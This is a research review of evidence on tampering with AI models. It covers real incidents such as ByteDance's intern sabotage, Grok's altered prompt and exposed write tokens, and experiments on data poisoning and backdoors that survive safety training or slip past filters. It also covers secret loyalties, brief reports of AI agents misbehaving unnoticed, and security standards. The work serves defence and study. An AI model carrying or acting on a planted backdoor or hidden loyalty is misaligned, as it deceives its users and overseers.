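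ShadowRay fits the view that criminals with access to a training system would rather make quick money than alter a model, but it is weak evidence that no model was altered. An outside firm discovered the campaigns, most victims remain unnamed, and there is no public record of any victim comparing its checkpoints or datasets with earlier copies.

LiteLLM is a software library that gives programs a common way to call models from different companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public store for Python packages. These versions stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them, but there are no reports that they changed any model. The project's maintainers traced the problem to a compromised security scanner in their build process. Engineers at FutureSearch noticed the attack when a fault in the malicious code overloaded a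 machine, and PyPI blocked the versions within hours.

Mercor, one of the companies affected, recruits specialists to write and grade training data for AI developers. It confirmed the breach on 31 March 2026, and an extortion group claimed to have its data. *WIRED* reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. The public reports concern theft, although an intruder able to edit a supplier's post-training data would be well placed to poison a model. The reports do not describe any altered training examples, or any comparison that would have found them.

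The table lists what is publicly known about each case. "None reported" means no alteration is publicly known, which is weaker evidence than a check that found none.

| Case | Access gained | Data or weights exposed | Alteration found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Data-processing workers, several internal clusters, private code | Credentials, internal and private datasets, four code repositories | Private source code changed but never released; no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets |
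| OpenAI, July 2026 | Administrator access in parts of its research infrastructure | Internal credentials; no effect on customer data | Cached software image replaced; no evidence that any workload ran it |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Customer accounts and development machines | Secrets, billing information, datasets, incomplete weights | None reported |
| Cursor, October 2026 | Shared training records (read-only), internal tools, extension cache | Coding records, credentials, archived source code, support data | Altered copies of one extension; no model |
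| Ray clusters, 2023–2025 | Ability to run programs on exposed clusters | Credentials; models and datasets on some clusters | Mining software installed; no altered model reported |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Ability to publish releases of the library | Credentials on computers that installed it | Two malicious releases; no altered model reported |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Internal systems, through the LiteLLM compromise | Company data, possibly including clients' training data | None reported |

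## Has anyone actually altered a model or its training this way?

Two companies have confirmed unauthorised changes. In 2024 an intern at ByteDance interfered with model training, and in 2025 someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Neither company described an outside break-in, and nobody has reported a backdoor in the weights in either case. Elsewhere, security researchers found that they could have altered models or datasets, but found no evidence that anyone had. The best-known claim of a real backdoor in a major model concerns DeepSeek R1, and the evidence for it is much weaker than some people who repeat it suggest.

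### ByteDance's intern

On 19 October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project (translation published by Futurism). The project belonged to its commercial technology team, which works on advertising. ByteDance said its commercial projects, online services and large models were unaffected. It had dismissed the intern two months earlier. It made the statement in response to a report on the messaging app WeChat, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

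The company did not explain what the intern had done. Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* mentions malicious code, but takes the details from online rumours, including that the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. An insider told Yicai that the incident happened at the end of June. Other rumours put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) and millions of dollars. ByteDance called these reports exaggerated but gave no figure of its own, so the $10 million in the headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (2024) is unconfirmed.

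This is the clearest public case of someone deliberately interfering with a company's model training. It was sabotage, and no report suggests that the intern wanted a model to serve anyone's interests. It is unclear whether any weights changed. Malicious code in a training job can corrupt the numbers the job produces, but it can also make the job crash or run slowly, which would disrupt training but leave the last good checkpoint intact.

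The intern already had access to the systems involved. An industry insider told Yicai that ByteDance had failed to isolate permissions, meaning it had not limited what each person could reach. Because the intern interfered with their own team's work, ByteDance would have had to restrict what individual members could do to their colleagues' training jobs, not just keep teams out of each other's systems.

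### Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives an example in which a user had asked about a baseball player's salary. xAI later said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's response bot on X at about 3:15 that morning. The new text was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also said whoever made the change had bypassed its review process for prompts.

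The change to the serving system altered the instructions in Grok's prompt, not its weights. Grok's strange answers stopped within a few hours, as one would expect if engineers only had to restore the old text. Someone using the same weights with a different prompt would not have seen the behaviour. A change to the weights, by contrast, carries over to copies of them and to later models that start from them.

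Almost everything known about the cause comes from xAI, including the claim that the change was unauthorised. The company did not say who made it or what happened to them. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks on employees' changes and published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, though publication alone doesn't prove that Grok is running the same text.

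### Write access that nobody is known to have misused

Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link to download them from the company's cloud storage. The link should have only let people read those files, but Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that it gave full control over the whole storage account. Anyone with the link could read 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, and could delete or overwrite files, including the models.

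Wiz, a cloud security company, was mainly worried that an attacker could put malicious code into the model files, whose format allows code to run when a program opens them. An attacker with the same access could also have replaced the weights with altered ones. Users had little reason to be suspicious, because the instructions in Microsoft's repository told them to download the files from that address.

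The link had been on GitHub since July 2020. It was due to expire in October 2021, but its expiry date was extended to 2051. Microsoft disabled it on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft (2023) admitted that its scanner had flagged the link earlier and that it had wrongly treated the warning as a false positive.

Microsoft investigated and concluded that customers had not been at risk. In its public statement, it discussed the private information that outsiders could read, but didn't mention that they could also overwrite files, or describe any check of the models. Logs might not have shown whether anyone had changed the models. According to Wiz, the owner of a storage account has to switch on the logs that record the use of such links, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, keeps its default usage figures for only 93 days. Comparing the stored models with the researchers'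 original copies would have been a better check.

The second case involved many more organisations. In November 2023 Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security searched public code for Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports 1,681 valid tokens with access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of the tokens, 655 had write permission, 77 of them for organisations' accounts. The accounts open to changes included those behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, three well-known families of public models. Lanyado also had write access to 14 datasets, each downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month.

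Lanyado created a new model repository called "test" in Meta's account, which proved that an outsider could publish under Meta's name. Lanyado did not report altering any existing model, and many of the organisations revoked their tokens on the day they heard from Lasso. But the tokens had been public before Lanyado found them, and there is no public account of the owners checking their repositories for unauthorised changes. Working credentials were still exposed in 2026, when the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face found some in a public dataset.

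Smith and Ingram cite 2024 research showing that TensorFlow, another widely used library for building models, was open to a similar attack. Its developers had misconfigured their automated build system in ways that would have let an attacker create malicious releases.

These cases are good evidence that an attacker could have altered widely used models without much skill, but weak evidence about whether anyone did. They mostly involve public models and the tools around them, and a leading company's private training cluster may be better protected.

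### Did text on GitHub backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous writer known for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), kept a public GitHub collection of them for more than 25 models. In late January 2025, a short request that referred to Pliny's work got R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to drop its restrictions. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) concluded that R1 must have learned this from the GitHub collection, and called it a real-world case of data poisoning.

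They observed that the prompt worked, by their account without a live internet connection, and inferred that DeepSeek had trained on the collection. They offer no sample of DeepSeek's training data, no confirmation from the company and no control test. As confirmation, they cite Figueroa's own post on X. They also recall a prediction from July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models. The timing fits, but it would fit any text from mid-2024 that ended up in R1's training data, whether or not that text caused the behaviour.

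Several other explanations remain. The prompt may have been an ordinary jailbreak, since the user asked R1 outright to free itself, and R1 might have done so whatever name was in the request. Repeating the request with an invented name would have tested this easily. R1's training data might also have included news stories or social media posts about Pliny, which would have let it infer what the user wanted. Even if DeepSeek did train on the collection, R1 may have learned about jailbreaks from it in the same way it learned everything else in its data. That would be a safety problem, but it wouldn't mean that someone had planted a trigger.

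Web search can also produce this effect. Pliny later got obscene song lyrics out of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and some observers again blamed poisoned training data. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks disagrees in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. He says a key phrase led Qwen's search tool to Pliny's GitHub page, and the text there got past the model's safeguards, which would require no change to Qwen's training. This explanation fits R1 less well if R1 really was offline.

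Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1, and cite the case as evidence that attacks on AI integrity are already happening. Their only source is the post by Figueroa and Pliny. They overstate that post, which supports only a hypothesis worth testing.

Outsiders can't easily test the claim, because DeepSeek has not released R1's training data. Despite its title, Leon's (2025) *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* reports a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, because proprietary datasets were out of reach. Finding Pliny's text in such an archive would show that DeepSeek could have collected it, but not that the text survived DeepSeek's filters or had any effect. Even if the claim is true, it involved no break-in, since Pliny posted the text on a public site and DeepSeek's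 own data pipeline would have added it to the training data.

Another odd finding about R1 looks more like a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 answered a programming request with secure code, but its answer had severe security flaws when the researchers added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet. A backdoor could cause this, but so could a side effect of training R1 to treat Tibet as a sensitive subject. The size of the effect is also in doubt, because a commenter on gersonkroiz's Shortform who read DeepSeek's answers in a separate test thought the code was insecure even when the request had no added context. If someone did plant the behaviour, it could have been DeepSeek itself, and nothing in the finding points to an intruder.

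### What the lack of a confirmed backdoor shows

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone breaking into a leading developer's systems and backdooring its model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a way to plant a backdoor by making small changes to a model without retraining it, but this was a research demonstration, not an attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a section on "infrastructure tampering", but the known changes from that intrusion were to software and source code, not to model weights.

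How much we can infer from this absence depends on how likely a real case would be to become public. The developer or someone else would have to detect the backdoor and then disclose it. Suppose, for illustration, that developers detect one backdoor in five and half of the detected cases become public, so each backdoor has a 10% chance of becoming known. If there had been five backdoors, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. The absence of confirmed cases would then be very little evidence against there having been five. It would be strong evidence if each backdoor had an 80% chance of becoming known, because the chance of hearing about none would be about 0.03%.

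Nobody knows the true figures, but the first situation seems closer to reality. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor, and companies have been slow to discuss even the incidents they knew about. ByteDance spoke publicly two months after it dismissed the intern, when the story was already circulating. For more than a day, xAI ignored reporters' questions about behaviour that anyone on X could see.

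OpenAI's experience with its own AI agents also suggests that a developer can miss much of what happens on its own systems. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026), reported that outside researchers had uncovered many of the incidents in which these agents misbehaved, and that the company had failed to notice some of them for months. Two people close to the company said the count kept rising as staff went through internal logs. These incidents did not involve intruders altering models, but the agents' actions had left logs, and poisoned data from an outside source might leave no comparable trace. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), OpenAI has become more open, disclosing six more incidents in September 2026 and starting a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

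The confirmed cases were also easy to notice. Grok's answers to questions about baseball discussed South Africa, and the intern disrupted work that colleagues were presumably waiting for. A less noticeable change to either system might never have become public.

The lack of confirmed cases is much stronger evidence against frequent or clumsy attacks than against a few careful ones, especially if the attackers have not yet used their backdoors. If attackers were regularly swapping models, or using backdoors to do visible damage, some victim or outside researcher would probably have found out by now. The lack of cases is also poor evidence that such an attack would be difficult, since few people with the necessary access may have tried.

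## How little tampering is enough to change a model's behaviour?

In experiments, 250 poisoned documents have been enough to give a language model a simple backdoor, and that number stayed about the same as the models and their training data grew. Behaviours more useful to an attacker have required much more poisoned data or have faded in later training. Because there are so few real cases to study, the evidence comes from researchers who poisoned models themselves, mostly models far smaller than the ones leading companies sell.

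### The 250-document result

Earlier work on poisoning pre-training data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is a lot of text, so the attack seemed to get harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the datasets ranged from about 12 billion to about 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination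 three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

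The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Few attackers would want it, since users would notice at once. A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and its success also depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) gave a similar result. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the language switch to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to these results, on which a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about a sixth.

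### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on the same sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were harmful. One set contained helpful answers to dangerous requests, another contained hostile commentary on Joe Biden, and a third taught a backdoor that made the model write insecure code.

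Larger models picked up more of the harmful behaviour from the first two sets. The trend was similar for the backdoor but not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger models learned less. Without Gemma 2 the trend is significant for all three sets, but dropping a family after seeing its results is risky. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually easy to poison, in which case the larger ones were not especially robust.

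Banerjee and Aarne cite both papers for the claim that models get easier to backdoor as they grow, but neither paper quite shows this. The 2025 experiments needed about the same number of documents at every model size, and the 2024 backdoor trend could be due to chance. Souly and colleagues do argue that attacks get easier in practice, because a bigger dataset offers more places to plant the same 250 documents. That is reasonable as long as the number stays constant.

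### Do backdoors survive safety training?

A backdoor planted in pre-training is useful to an attacker only if it survives post-training. The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to misbehave under certain conditions, for example to write insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year had changed, then gave them standard safety training. The backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Training the models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could hide it instead of removing it. But the researchers had installed these backdoors directly, by fine-tuning, so it remained unclear whether the effect of a few poisoned web pages in pre-training would also last.

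Early evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training was mixed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data and found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived post-training, while those that made it answer harmful requests mostly did not. Souly and colleagues later took a model with the language-switching backdoor and trained it on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. This test favoured the defender, since the examples taught the model to avoid exactly what the backdoor made it do. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can only hope that ordinary safety examples cover it.

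The strongest evidence that pre-training backdoors can last comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent issue an attacker's command that would run on the user's computer, and the researchers counted a success if the agent did so at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt. The final success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest with one kind of trigger, and from 2.1% to 10.5% with another. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

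These backdoors took a lot of poison, though, since a share of 0.1% here means about 100 million tokens, or some 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the less effective trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents of the gibberish experiment. So a similar amount of poison reliably produced gibberish in a model fresh from pre-training, but only rarely produced a harmful action in a finished agent. Even a 1.4% rate matters, because a widely used agent handles millions of requests.

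*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that size had the opposite effect. The poisoned data made models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights favour one company over a rival, in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones kept less than 15%. One possible explanation is that a general preference affects many ordinary answers, which gives fine-tuning many chances to correct it, while clean data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger. But the two experiments also differed in model size, data and fine-tuning method, and neither team tested this explanation.

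### Poison that filters miss

The poisoned documents in these experiments mostly stated or showed the behaviour that the researchers wanted to plant, so a filter could look for that behaviour. Other research suggests that poisoned data can be much harder to detect.

Subliminal learning transfers a trait from one model to another through unrelated data, but it works poorly between model families. When researchers in 2025 tried to transfer a trait from OpenAI's GPT-4o to the Chinese model Qwen, the effect almost vanished. Research on inductive backdoors, also from 2025, found that a model can infer both a trigger and a harmful response from examples that contain neither, so a filter that checks examples one by one might let them all through.

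In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) transferred a hidden preference between different model families. They fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers from another model that had been instructed to favour a particular subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Each of the four filters they measured on these datasets caught less than 6% of the poisoned data and flagged clean data at similar rates. One of the four was a language model given a full description of the attack. Paraphrasing every answer weakened the effect but did not remove it. GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers after training on the original Reagan data, and in 60% after training on the paraphrased version.

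The same kind of informed filter caught every sample in two datasets from the inductive-backdoor research. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting such data. This filter can detect it in those two datasets at least, but it relies on the defender already knowing what to look for, and real defenders rarely know that much.

Phantom Transfer also doesn't fit the pattern in which a constant number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of dataset size. Its success depended on the share of the dataset that was poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In the main experiments, all of the data was poisoned. An attacker would have to control a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, which is plausible for an employee or a data supplier but not for someone posting on the web.

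### How good would a filter have to be?

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to argue that even an extremely accurate filter would let through enough poison for an attack to work. They put the amount needed at about 287,000 tokens, based on 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each. If a filter catches a share r of the poison, the attacker has to submit 287,000 / (1 − r) tokens for that many to survive, or about 287 million at r = 99.9%. That is 0.00029% of the corpus for the model they imagine, which has 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion training tokens.

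The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on several assumptions. The least important is document length. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which raises the total to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus.

It matters much more whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale. The imagined model is about 385 times as large as the biggest one in the experiments, and so is its dataset. If the attacker needed a constant share of the data beyond 13 billion weights, instead of a constant number of documents, about 160 million poisoned tokens would have to survive the filter to maintain the 0.00016% share. The attacker would have to submit 160 billion. The results give no sign of such a change, and 250 documents remained enough while the data grew more than twentyfold. But companies also train on far more text per weight than the experiments did. Ai2 gave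 its larger Olmo 3 model more than 170 tokens per weight, while the highest ratio in the 250-document experiments was about 40.

The calculation also treats the filter as catching each poisoned document independently and with the same probability. But documents written for the same purpose tend to be similar, so a filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An attacker who has to submit 250,000 documents instead of 250 also gives the defender many more chances to notice a pattern and search for the rest. At the other extreme, a filter that catches only 6% of the poison raises the amount needed from 287,000 tokens to about 306,000. It would be wrong to combine Phantom Transfer's low detection rate with the gibberish backdoor's low document count, because neither experiment achieved both.

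Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter removes no good data, which they admit is unrealistic. If their filter wrongly removed 1% of clean text, it would discard a trillion tokens, roughly 3,500 for every poisoned token it caught. The developer could probably tolerate the loss if it were spread evenly, since companies already discard a lot of web text. The loss would do more harm if it fell mainly on valuable material such as code or writing about computer security. No team could check a trillion flagged tokens by hand to recover the good ones.

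Graf and colleagues measured how much poisoned text survives ordinary filtering. They took a sample of about 182,000 web pages, simulated poisoned comments on the 3.4% that had comment sections, and ran the pages through filters Ai2 had used to prepare training data. The step that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those pages survived the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page would reach the training data, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 through.

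Quality filters removed 94.5% of poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of page with its original comments. They hardly distinguished poisoned text from ordinary text, so a developer can't assume that existing quality filters come anywhere near the 99.9% in the calculation. The 0.00029% is best read as an illustration of how much a few missed documents could matter, since an attack on a leading model might take far more poison or, with a weak filter, far less.

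### What internal access adds

Someone with write access to the training data can add examples to a fine-tuning set after the filters have run. Adding them late also helps the attacker, because further training on clean data can remove a backdoor. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, training on about 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

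A single employee or contractor could write 90 examples, and someone who runs a small fine-tuning dataset could supply the 40% or more of its data that Phantom Transfer seems to need. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *(A)iSpy* that compromised training software can also strengthen very small amounts of poison in image classifiers, from almost no effect to near-total success.

So an outsider might manage a crude backdoor, but internal access makes it much easier to plant one that works reliably and passes the filters. Most attention has gone to the 250 documents on the web, but this supports Banerjee and Aarne's worry that companies vet post-training data too lightly.

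### From simple backdoors to secret loyalties

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two scales for hidden behaviours. One is how widely the behaviour activates, and the other is how freely the model acts, from giving one fixed response to doing whatever it thinks would help its principal. The gibberish backdoor and an agent that issues one fixed command are at the low end of both scales.

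Only one of these experiments uses the same training method to compare a simple backdoor with something closer to a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, and this worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. Their narrow secret loyalty needed the full training set of about 60,000 conversations to activate in 70% to 77% of suitable test conversations. Many of those conversations taught the model when not to act, so 60,000 is not a reliable measure of the minimum. The simple backdoor also needed more examples before it rarely activated without its trigger. It still activated on 21% of inputs without the trigger after about 1,000 examples, and this fell to 1% only by 16,000.

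Loyalties may not always take this much data. If loyalties and backdoors differ mainly in the model's abilities, as Banerjee and Aarne argue, the same poisoned data could produce a simple backdoor in a weak model and a loyalty in a capable one. Inductive backdoors, in which models generalise well beyond their examples, give this some support. Lamerton and Roger's results so far do not, since their loyalty activated about 70% of the time in models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. However, all three models are small by current standards, and the experiment did not test whether the largest could have learned the loyalty from less data.

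A model that reliably favours someone may still be far from a loyal agent. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* distinguishes subtle favouritism from strategic reasoning on behalf of a principal, and the preferences in Phantom Transfer are clearly favouritism. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoned web text could instil a sophisticated loyalty, because the attacker has too little control over what the model learns from it. The small number of documents needed is therefore a good reason to worry about simple backdoors, but a much weaker reason to worry about secret loyalties instilled through public web text. An insider who can choose tens of thousands of training examples is a more plausible source of secret loyalties.

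## What security levels have been proposed for AI labs, and do they cover tampering?

RAND, a US research organisation, has proposed two sets of five security levels for AI companies, one for protecting model weights and the other for protecting research ideas. Both are mainly about theft. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, has drafted a standard for the highest level that also covers tampering, but the group acknowledges that current methods of detecting poisoned data won't stop a skilled attacker.

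### RAND's levels for model weights

RAND (2024) wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* to give companies and governments a shared way to discuss how well a company protects its models. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies, six national security officials and two specialists in insider threats. They also reviewed academic papers, government documents and reports of real attacks.

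The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. The list includes unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, wiretaps, compromised suppliers and a military takeover of the building. Most of the vectors have worked in real attacks. They included a few of the vectors because experts thought them likely, or knew of real cases that were still secret.

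RAND then defined five categories of attacker by the people, time, money and existing access available for one operation. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each category was to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company. RAND generally put a protective measure in the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack it blocks. For example, eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest categories but higher for states, so a company needs defences against those vectors only at SL4 or SL5. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts.

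| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
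| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee's access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, hardware that shields weights while they are in use, four independent layers of security |
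| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Protection against insiders starts only at SL3, and RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because protecting against either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ.

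The levels match defences to attackers, but they don't specify which attackers a company should prepare for. RAND also says the levels are not a complete standard and that a security team should use them to inform its own decisions.

RAND limited its work to the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It chose weights because they are extremely expensive to train but cheap to run once stolen, and because a company can control access to them more easily than to training data, which often comes from public sources. RAND acknowledged that integrity matters but left it out of scope. It also left data poisoning off its list of attack vectors because poisoning is less likely to help someone steal weights.

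### The first SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, includes security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is based on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls the catalogue probably the most comprehensive of its kind, with over 1,000 controls in 20 families.

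The SL5 standard is an "overlay" that repeats the text of selected NIST controls and adds instructions for AI companies, so organisations that already follow the NIST catalogue can see what SL5 adds. Version 0.1 includes 43 controls, counting the narrower "enhancements" that NIST attaches to some of them. To meet SL5, a company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security frameworks. Later versions should specify these controls.

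The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. It therefore started with the measures that take years to prepare. Buildings have to meet the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secrets, including unbroken walls, shielding against radio leaks and double-door entrances. AI chips need protected storage for their cryptographic keys and a way to block the host computer from accessing their memory, and chip makers have to design in these features before production begins. Companies also need time to set up staff vetting, with five levels of sensitivity based on what each person can access.

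In the proposed design, the company's SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and run only code that the company has tested and signed. Each enclave is in a single building.

Unlike RAND, Thiergart and colleagues name integrity as an aim. They include a model's inputs in what needs protection, because an attacker could use them to poison or backdoor the model. They would hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it. People would review all or a sample of the items that the software flags or can't classify, so poisoned data that the software mistakes for clean data could enter without human review. They say that reliable detection is an open research problem and that the best available measures are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

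Even under this standard, protection against tampering is partly optional. The intelligence agencies' building rules that apply to a company depend on whether it is mainly worried about the theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

### Levels for research ideas

In July 2026 RAND extended its security levels to "algorithmic insights", the new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. Unlike a model's weights, which fill a very large file, a valuable idea may be passed on in a short conversation, so the attackers to worry about include people who chat with researchers at conferences or read a screen over someone's shoulder.

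Of the 44 attack vectors listed, 38 are described as inherited from the 2024 report and six as new, although the two lists don't match item for item. The five insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same attacker categories as SL1 to SL5. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 turns this into formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and bans personal devices from AI research. ISL4 adds encryption between compartments and strict rules on foreign travel. At ISL5, nobody may work remotely on the protected ideas, and staff might live on site. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its ideas.

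One of the six new vectors is data poisoning, but it is included only as a way to make a model leak secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider integrity only where it affects confidentiality. Their measures could still help indirectly against tampering, because their definition of insights includes methods for cleaning and selecting data, and keeping these methods secret makes poisoning harder. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force, similarly warned in a talk called *Security* that stolen research secrets could lead to better-informed sabotage.

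### Guarded weights, poisoned data

Even if a company put in place every SL5 measure that RAND lists and nobody could copy its weights, its next model could still have a backdoor from the start. This could happen if the company trained the model on web text that included a few hundred poisoned documents, or on examples from a compromised supplier, and the company would then protect that model as carefully as a clean one.

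The main objection to using RAND's security levels as a general measure of AI security is that they don't adequately cover integrity. Banerjee and Aarne write that integrity has no equivalent of RAND's framework, which maps the threats, defines levels and gives concrete guidance. They are right about both RAND reports. The SL5 standard fills part of the gap, but only for the highest level, and it relies on screening that it describes as inadequate against skilled attackers. A company that wants protection against criminals or a disgruntled employee still has no matching set of integrity measures.

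Banerjee and Aarne propose adding integrity protections to SL3, SL4 and SL5 instead of creating a separate scale, so that companies don't have to follow competing standards. NIST would write the SL3 protections first and leave SL5 until the technology matures. The protections would include records of where data came from, approval by several people and checks that the weights in use are the ones the company approved. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies tell the government how they protect both the integrity of training and the secrecy of weights.

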